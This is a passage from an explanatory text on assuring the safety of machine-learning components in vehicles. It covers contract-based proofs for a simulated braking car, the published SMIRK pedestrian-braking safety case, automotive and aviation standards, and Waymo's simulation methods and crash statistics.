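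A road vehicle needs far more than that. If a regulator wanted 99.9% confidence that the car breaks its contract in fewer than one run in a million, the formula for passed tests would require 6.9 million runs without a failure. Each run took about 7 seconds here, so the same computer would need about a year and a half, or about a year with the makers' guarantees. Even then, the result for the car could not exceed 99%, because that is the figure assumed for the brakes.

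### Replacing one part

A carmaker that relies on whole-car tests has to repeat all of them after retraining its camera network. With contracts, it has to recheck only the perception contract, and only in the 65% of conditions where the camera matters. The proofs about the safety filter and the median do not depend on the camera, and the brakes have not changed.

This saving depends on the new part meeting the contract that the others rely on. If the new network is accurate only to 30 centimetres, someone has to raise the braking threshold and prove the last step again. The contracts must also cover every way the parts affect each other. None of these contracts covers computing time, for example, so a larger network that delivered its reading two steps late could undermine the argument without breaking any of them.

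Statistical evidence can also stop applying when another part of the car changes, whereas a proof about the filter covers every possible run and so still holds. The 93.34% for perception is a rate over the runs that this particular car produces. If the makers changed only the controller, so that the car followed at 40 metres instead of 15, vehicles would look smaller to the same camera and its error rate might rise. The old test results would no longer apply. Engineers could avoid this by testing the camera separately at each range of distances, as was done for each position in the TaxiNet error table, but this would take many more tests.

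### Assumptions taken on trust

The tool records assumptions and uses them to calculate the final figure, but cannot check them. The makers' guarantees affect that figure most, because the calculation treats them as certain.

Judging by the published counts, these guarantees appear not to hold even in the simulation. If perception never failed in the guaranteed conditions, a test across all conditions should have had a lower failure rate than a test of the difficult 65% alone, about 3.6% compared with 5.4%. The actual rate was 6.1%. The pass rate in that direct test, 93.88%, is also below the 95.59% minimum that the combined analysis gives for the same perception contract. If that minimum were correct, about 158 failures or fewer would be expected in 3,594 runs, and 220 would be extremely unlikely. The two tests may have differed in some way that the printed cases do not show, but a likely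 explanation is that the simulated radar or laser was sometimes off by more than the allowed 10 centimetres in conditions where the analysis assumed it was accurate. In that case, the proof about the median is still correct, but the 94.59% is too high.

The formula for adding up failures allows for failures with a common cause, but the median of the three sensor readings does not. The median works when two of the sensors are right, which the simulation makes likely. It also works when the radar reads too high and the laser too low, as may happen in snow behind a narrow car, because the camera's reading is then in the middle. The simulated camera is nearly always right, since weather does not affect it. On a real road, snow could blind the camera and the laser together, and spray could push two readings in the same direction. The median distance would then be wrong, and the simulation cannot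 show how often this would happen because it gives each sensor a separate cause of failure.

Vin and colleagues also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. This matters little to the arithmetic, because if two results each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%, whether or not they are independent. The assumption matters more if it leads engineers to overlook a shared source of error, such as a faulty model of tyre grip used for both the brake figure and the simulator. Vin and colleagues limit their claims to the simulated system and leave differences between the simulator and the road to future work.

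### Cheaper proofs for conventional components

Until recently, the proofs would have been the most laborious part of such an argument. Vin and colleagues describe some of the proofs for the car as highly non-trivial. Language models can now do much of the proving.

Engineers can rely on a machine-written proof without trusting the machine. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a language model that produces nonsense has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

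Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project in which the AI company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Nobody could review either amount by hand, so confidence in the proofs has to come from the checker.

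The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs for every input under 64 megabytes, rather than a sample, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that its output is correct, so they could hold even for a library that decodes a photograph into the wrong picture.

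This makes proof a realistic option for much of the ordinary software in an AI system, such as the code that prepares camera images or the car's safety filter. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications, models and assumptions are now the bottleneck, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. In the braking example, the key assumption is that the car slows by 0.9 metres per second at each step. If a wet road halved that figure, every proof would still pass the checker, but the car would need 3.51 metres to stop instead of 1.89 and would end up 3.46 metres from the car in front.

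## Pedestrian braking (SMIRK): a complete published safety case

The argument that ScenicProver assembled for the simulated car starts from contracts. It does not explain why an accuracy of 10 centimetres is good enough, or what the car should do when a sensor receives unfamiliar input. A safety case has to document the answers to such questions so that an assessor can challenge them.

Companies rarely publish safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) presents a complete one for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Researchers and industry partners produced it in a two-year Swedish project, which also released the code, images and test reports. The project used AMLAS, a method from the University of York described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous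 Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021).

### How SMIRK brakes

SMIRK helps drivers avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. When this falls below four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

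Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain as small as they could. It is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the requirements concern pedestrians within 80 metres.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

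A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements". An argument is a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the lowest claims. Context defines what a claim covers. An assumption is a statement that the writers deliberately leave unsupported.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing these parts as a diagram. It began at York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

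| Element | Shape | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy (how lower claims support a higher one) | Parallelogram | Argue from tests |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | The independent test results |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The operational design domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The hazard analysis produced the right safety requirements |
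| Justification | Oval marked J | Formal methods are not mature enough for a network this complex |

Solid arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows run from the claim to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has argued for yet. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stress that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true. The diagram does let a reader see which step to dispute.

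### From the road to a test result

One branch of the SMIRK case runs as follows:

1. **System requirement.** SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. **Hazards.** SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, since the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.
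3. **Requirements on the learned component.** It must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and it must reject inputs unlike its training data.
4. **Measurable limits.** Among others, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and may make at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres.
5. **Requirement on the data.** A table in the safety case links the 7% limit to one data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian in the domain. The simulator has eight: six adults in various clothes, a child and a construction worker.
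6. **Data.** Each of the eight appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Borg and colleagues used three of them to develop the detector, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so the detector had never met the people in the final test.
7. **Test result.** Engineers from a company that had not helped to build the detector ran it on 208,884 images. Within 50 metres it missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%.

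The result is far inside the limit, but the limit has weak support. Borg and colleagues took the related requirement of 93% accuracy from a worked example in AMLAS and based the 7% limit on earlier research. They then checked that SMIRK worked acceptably with such values. Nobody calculated how many pedestrians a car could hit if its detector missed them in 7% of images, or decided how many would be acceptable.

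### The check for unfamiliar inputs

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Borg and colleagues switched this check off for objects within 10 metres because it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at that range.

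The detector needs this filter to meet the limit on false detections. On the verification images, the two versions compare as follows:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
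| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The filter rejected every cube and pyramid in the test. Most of the remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been correct. With the filter, the system missed about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. TaxiNet's guard also discarded usable pictures, but it could get another one, whereas the driver has to brake when SMIRK's filter rejects a real pedestrian.

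The last row of the table casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the detector with its filter meets all the requirements. The 2022 text states the requirement as 99% of five-image sequences, so only 1% may contain two or more misses, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the filter it meets only the 3% limit.

The filter also rejects some pedestrians far more often than others, which the averages don't show. It turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker and 13 were of the woman in business clothes. Since all three people in the verification set appear in the same scenarios, each should account for about 29,000 images at this range. The filter's miss rate for the construction worker is therefore about 9%, which is above the 7% limit.

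A likely reason is that nobody dressed like a construction worker appears in the training images. The full data set includes every type of pedestrian, as the data requirement specifies, but the part used for training has only three types. Borg and colleagues checked the results for children separately and found them comfortably within the limits. They also require the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the construction worker is evidence that it does not.

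Even these figures describe single images, but once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection could therefore stop the car from braking for that person at all. The 2,546 rejections would affect only a few of the construction worker's 616 scenarios if they came in long runs, but could affect most of them if they were scattered. As with the braking car's missed images, the rate per image does not show which happened.

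### Tests of the whole braking system

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in the simulator, using 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 in which a simple shape crossed the road. They then repeated each scenario with its numerical parameters randomly changed by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the construction worker, it braked as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds.

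The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 tests. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to 3. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and had barely slowed when it hit them. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision. That is defensible when someone appears too close to avoid, but an assessor who saw only "25 of 25 passed" would not know about the two collisions.

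The choice of scenarios has a gap too. Pedestrian, direction, distance and speed can be combined in 2,430 ways, and Borg and colleagues selected 25 combinations meant to cover every pair of values. But six types of pedestrian and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. Only one scenario has the pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed.

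Even if SMIRK passed 50 independent runs drawn from real use, the formula for passed tests would support only the claim that it fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS organises this work into six stages, and each stage produces part of the argument. If something fails in one stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What developers have to show | What the SMIRK project did |
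|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements fall to the learned component | Assigned it both hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Safety requirements | That measurable requirements capture the intent | Wrote the limits and had reviewers inspect them |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Wrote 20 data requirements and checked the images against them |
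| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and its training were sound | Logged its decisions and tested on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept apart from development | Gave 208,884 images to a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold inside the whole system | Ran the braking scenarios and logged known errors |

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component. In its first diagram, they explicitly assume that the safety requirements given to that component are correct, and they leave the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. They wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) describe the original method in a journal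 article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

### What SACE adds

A companion method deals with the system around the component. Its developers at York, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), describe it in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE first appeared in 2022, and the July 2026 version revises its verification stage.

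The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument covers safety both inside and outside the defined operating context. Inside that context, developers must justify the context, find hazardous scenarios by studying the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings, and specify what safe operation means in those scenarios. They then carry the resulting requirements down through each level of the design, look for failures that the design introduces, and verify the result. Outside it, they must show that the system detects the boundary, handles the transition and has a way to keep risk low.

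SMIRK is a driver aid, not an autonomous system, but it would benefit from the same questions, such as what happens at dusk or when two people cross. An early version of its filter examined the whole camera image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. Borg and colleagues abandoned it because it could not pick out simple shapes, and the final filter examines only the area around a detected object. This change made SMIRK better at rejecting objects but removed a promising check on whether it was within its operational design domain.

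The driver's behaviour would also need analysis. The hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as controllable because the driver can brake. A driver who has come to rely on SMIRK may brake late, and tests of the detector cannot show how often this happens.

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although they describe defining it as extremely challenging. They also limit the method to work done before deployment and to one system at a time.

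### What Borg and colleagues conclude

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. The paper argues that it has shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its domain. It also finds that even this tiny domain needs a large safety case, with 34 separate items of argument and evidence.

The paper leaves open how much of the safety case would hold for a real car, and says the data and deployment stages would probably change most. The simulator contains only what someone has added to it, so the detector has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes have another, much simpler one. The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, also states that the case simply assumes that the external tools are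 sound and that the system complies with ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The industrial partners did not want their names attached to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what to the safety case. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the work. An assessor needs that record to check whether the reviewers were independent.

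*PCICF* (2025) begins to widen the domain by extending the SMIRK images to groups of up to three people, because scenes with a single pedestrian do not represent a city crossing.

### Car standards since 2022

ISO 21448 was still in development when the SMIRK project began, and became a full standard in 2022. It concerns harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun. Developers test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address. Its third edition dates from 2023.

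ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with other standards, using the example of a network that estimates the charge left in a battery. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system, and a function with complex sensors also needs ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle starts with a safety argument and safety requirements, before any work on data or models. AMLAS prescribes a similar order.

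It also inherits a weakness from the SMIRK branch. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the vehicle has already been turned into error rates for the AI component, and says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions. SMIRK's 7% is a small example of a figure that engineers set without that derivation.

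*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles, where a slow answer could delay steering. It finds the current solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections.

### Aviation's reliance on process

Aviation authorities have traditionally checked that a developer has met a fixed list of objectives, rather than asking for a safety case. For airborne software, the objectives are set out in the standard DO-178C and include the MC/DC coverage described earlier. The committee behind the standard has already settled why these objectives are enough, so the developer does not have to argue that they are.

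The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended this approach to machine learning, calling it "learning assurance". Developers follow a planned process to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the model will generalise to new inputs. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the agency's concept paper as its first usable guidance for applications that assist a human. A second issue in 2024 added applications in which people and AI work as a team, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, are preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

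The division is not absolute. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that EASA's guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, but that a NASA report described them as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems. Much of the evidence would also be the same, because learning assurance calls for data requirements, separate test data and independent verification, all of which SMIRK has.

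A safety case requires the developers to explain why their evidence is enough, whereas with a fixed list that falls to the committee that wrote it. A fixed list treats every applicant alike and leaves less room for persuasive writing. It works best when the committee has long experience with the technology, as it had with conventional software. A safety case lets developers deal with a hazard that no committee foresaw, but they also have the strongest interest in finding their own argument convincing.

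### Confirmation bias

That interest is the basis of the best-known objection. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

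The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among several published criticisms of assurance cases. Others are that engineers get little guidance on constructing a good argument and that the cases do not capture uncertainty well.

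Three features of the SMIRK case fit this worry, because each favours the conclusion the writers wanted to reach. The limit in the results is looser than the one in the requirement, the separate check covers children but not the construction worker, and a collision at 58 km/h counts as a pass. Ordinary oversight could explain all three, so they are not proof of bias.

One response is to make the search for objections part of the method. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. According to the formal description of GSN by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any element, including the context and the assumptions. The 2021 edition of GSN added symbols for such challenges. For SMIRK, a reviewer might write "the filter rejects people whose clothes were absent from the training data". The developers would then have to refute this with evidence, change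 the filter, or record the doubt and justify accepting it.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, builds on this idea. Developers have to state each step so that the lower claims, if true, establish the higher one. They also have to search for defeaters and record any doubts that remain. The approach's success still depends on someone thinking of the right objection. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the approach to self-driving cars.

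Independent review can help with that, though the SMIRK project had a lot of it. Reviewers inspected the requirements and the data plan individually before meeting to compare findings, a separate company tested the detector, and the paper was written for peer review. Yet the mismatch between 1% and 3% was still in the 2022 text. Most of the reviewers belonged to the project and shared its aims. Outsiders can find such problems because Borg and colleagues published their counts, which few companies do.

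### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson also found almost no careful evaluation of whether safety cases improve safety, and this objection is harder to answer. Serious accidents are rare, and a company that writes a thorough safety case probably takes other precautions too, so simply comparing accident rates would prove little. Defenders can reply that nobody has run controlled trials of process standards either, but aviation has decades of accident records for conventional software developed under its standards. No comparable record exists for learned components under either approach.

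## Waymo's driverless taxis: simulation, road miles and their limits

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. SMIRK had to handle one pedestrian at a time on an empty simulated road, but nobody could list every situation Waymo's cars will meet. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, by Waymo's count, enough to compare the evidence from before release with what happened on the road.

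### How Waymo decides that software is ready

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. To test how a taxi responds to a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van, engineers could first measure how soon the laser sensor detects a cyclist, which tests one component. They could then simulate thousands of speeds and positions, stage a few of them with a dummy on a closed course, and drive in traffic with a trained operator ready to take over. Each step is closer to real use than the one before but covers fewer cases.

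For each new version of its software, Waymo compares the results of its safety methods with acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The aim, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), is to avoid unreasonable risk. Waymo releases the software if the results together indicate that it is ready, then monitors whether the cars perform as it assumed when approving the release. Waymo argues that this process is adequate in a safety case, which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes as layered, dynamic and credible. "Dynamic" means that Waymo keeps revising the case as evidence arrives, and "credible" refers to a separate assessment of how well the evidence supports the claims.

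One standard for Waymo's software is a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. This is harder to beat than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be drunk would not start many of these crashes.

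Waymo has published its method but not a complete safety case with every threshold and result, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning line by line the way they can check SMIRK's.

### Replaying a drive

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control. The other road users repeat what they did in the recording, so the method works only while the new software drives much like the old.

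Suppose a car was recorded following 15 metres behind a Waymo taxi, with both travelling at 15 metres per second. In the replay, the new software slows the taxi to 10 metres per second for a plastic bag. The recorded car continues at 15 and hits the taxi three seconds later, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide a fault. If a driver gave way in the recording, the replayed driver gives way again, even if the new software does something that would have made a real driver keep going.

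Engineers therefore replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. This removes the false collision, but the result now depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

Waymo used this kind of "what if" simulation to analyse its early road tests. Whenever an operator took control, engineers simulated what would have happened if the operator had not. Over 6.1 million miles, this added 29 simulated contacts to 18 real ones. Without the simulated contacts, the software would have appeared safer because of the operators' skill.

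### Searching for failures

Recorded drives contain few dangerous moments, so engineers also generate scenes. They can vary a recording, draw scenes at random from a description (as ScenicProver does), or use a learned model to produce new traffic.

Falsification is a directed search for a scene in which the system breaks a requirement. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. Suppose three random runs give gaps of 4.0, 2.5 and 3.1 metres. The search keeps the second run, makes small changes to the pedestrian's speed and starting time, and gets 0.9 metres. Random testing would have recorded all four runs simply as passes, but the search continues from the closest one, and further changes may produce a collision.

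The search for failures needs limits, or it may rely on unrealistic behaviour, such as a pedestrian running at 40 km/h. Like the backward search from near collisions in the ACAS Xu case, it shows that a failure exists but not how often to expect it.

### Estimating rare events

Importance sampling can estimate how often. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each crash a smaller weight to compensate. If *p(x)* is the probability of scene *x* in real traffic and *q(x)* is its probability in the simulation, the estimated crash rate over *n* runs is

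*(1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash)*

Suppose that one in 10,000 drivers who cut in front of the car leaves a very small gap. The car crashes in 20% of those cases and never in the others, so the crash rate is 2 per 100,000 cut-ins. If engineers simulate 10,000 randomly sampled cut-ins, they have an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

Now they make half of the 10,000 runs small-gap cut-ins. About 1,000 runs end in a crash, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is

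*1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002*

which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 56 million runs to achieve the same precision.

The method can also give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in in 100,000, for a reason nobody suspected. The true rate is 3 per 100,000, but there is a 95% chance that the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no such crash. The engineers would probably still report 2 per 100,000 with a narrow margin of error. Errors in the traffic data used to set the weights also distort the estimate. If small gaps are three times as common on real roads as the engineers believe, they will estimate the rate of small-gap crashes at a third of its true value.

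### Checking the simulator

A simulator can model the sensors, the physics of the car or the behaviour of other people incorrectly. The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to test, but about one in 15 cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. These rates are rough because there were few track tests.

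Traffic is harder to check because people can act differently in the same situation. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali, Lambert and colleagues have each traffic model simulate 32 eight-second continuations of a real scene. They then use the simulated speeds, gaps and collisions to estimate how likely the real continuation was. This is a reasonable test of ordinary traffic, but few eight-second recordings include a near miss, so a model could score well and still be wrong about how people behave in one.

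*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates traffic designed to expose unknown failures. Its developers used it to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 6,000 runs, they estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not cause the crashes. The result does not show that the estimate is accurate, although the paper presents it as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates. The planner may crash that often on real roads, or the simulated drivers may be harder to avoid than real ones. Only Autoware's record on comparable roads could settle which.

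Learned world models are networks that generate what a car's sensors would detect next, given what the car does. In February 2026 Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera images and laser data together, including for events that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. Engineers could use it to test how the car handles a flood without waiting for one to happen.

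A generated scene can look convincing to a person and still give the car unrealistic sensor data. If the laser reflections from water are wrong, for example, the car might stop in the simulation but drive into the water on a real road. Instead of judging the scene by eye, engineers can test it better by recording a drive, generating the same scene, and checking that the software detects the same objects and makes the same decisions in both. They cannot do this for events that nobody has recorded, for which the world model would be most useful.

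### How many miles would be enough?

Road miles avoid these doubts about realism, but rare outcomes require a great many of them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure formula to deaths. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

*n ≥ −ln 0.05 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles*

A fleet that drives about 275 million miles without a death shows, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement to between 214 and 272 million miles.

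Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's number, but it does not demonstrate that Waymo's fatality rate is as low as the human rate. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count for Waymo would include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The miles also come from many software versions, whereas the formula assumes one system with a constant failure rate.

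Measuring the death rate is harder still. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

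### The crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the record already supports conclusions about them. Waymo's figures to June 2026 compare its crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
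| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals here are calculated as if the human baseline were exact, so they include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty about the baseline.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, a difference too small to be significant.

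Some of the city figures look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles driven there, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. It also leaves freeways out of its comparisons for now.

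### The human baseline

Waymo must report even very minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but human drivers often report nothing. To make the figures comparable, Waymo starts from police records for the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without this last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

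In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method. They read each crash report from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors because it can make a trivial bump look costly. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction.

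The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's own figure for that city, a 90% reduction, concerns injury crashes, so it does not contradict the 35% figure.

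This check uses an independent method, but its data are not entirely independent, because Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests that the wording of such descriptions matters. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. A language model that read only the operators' accounts classified just seven of them that way.

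Jang also examined the effect of empty cars, since a crash involving one has fewer people who could be hurt. About half of the driverless crashes happened with nobody in the automated vehicle. Counting only occupied cars removed 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer on the crash rate, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

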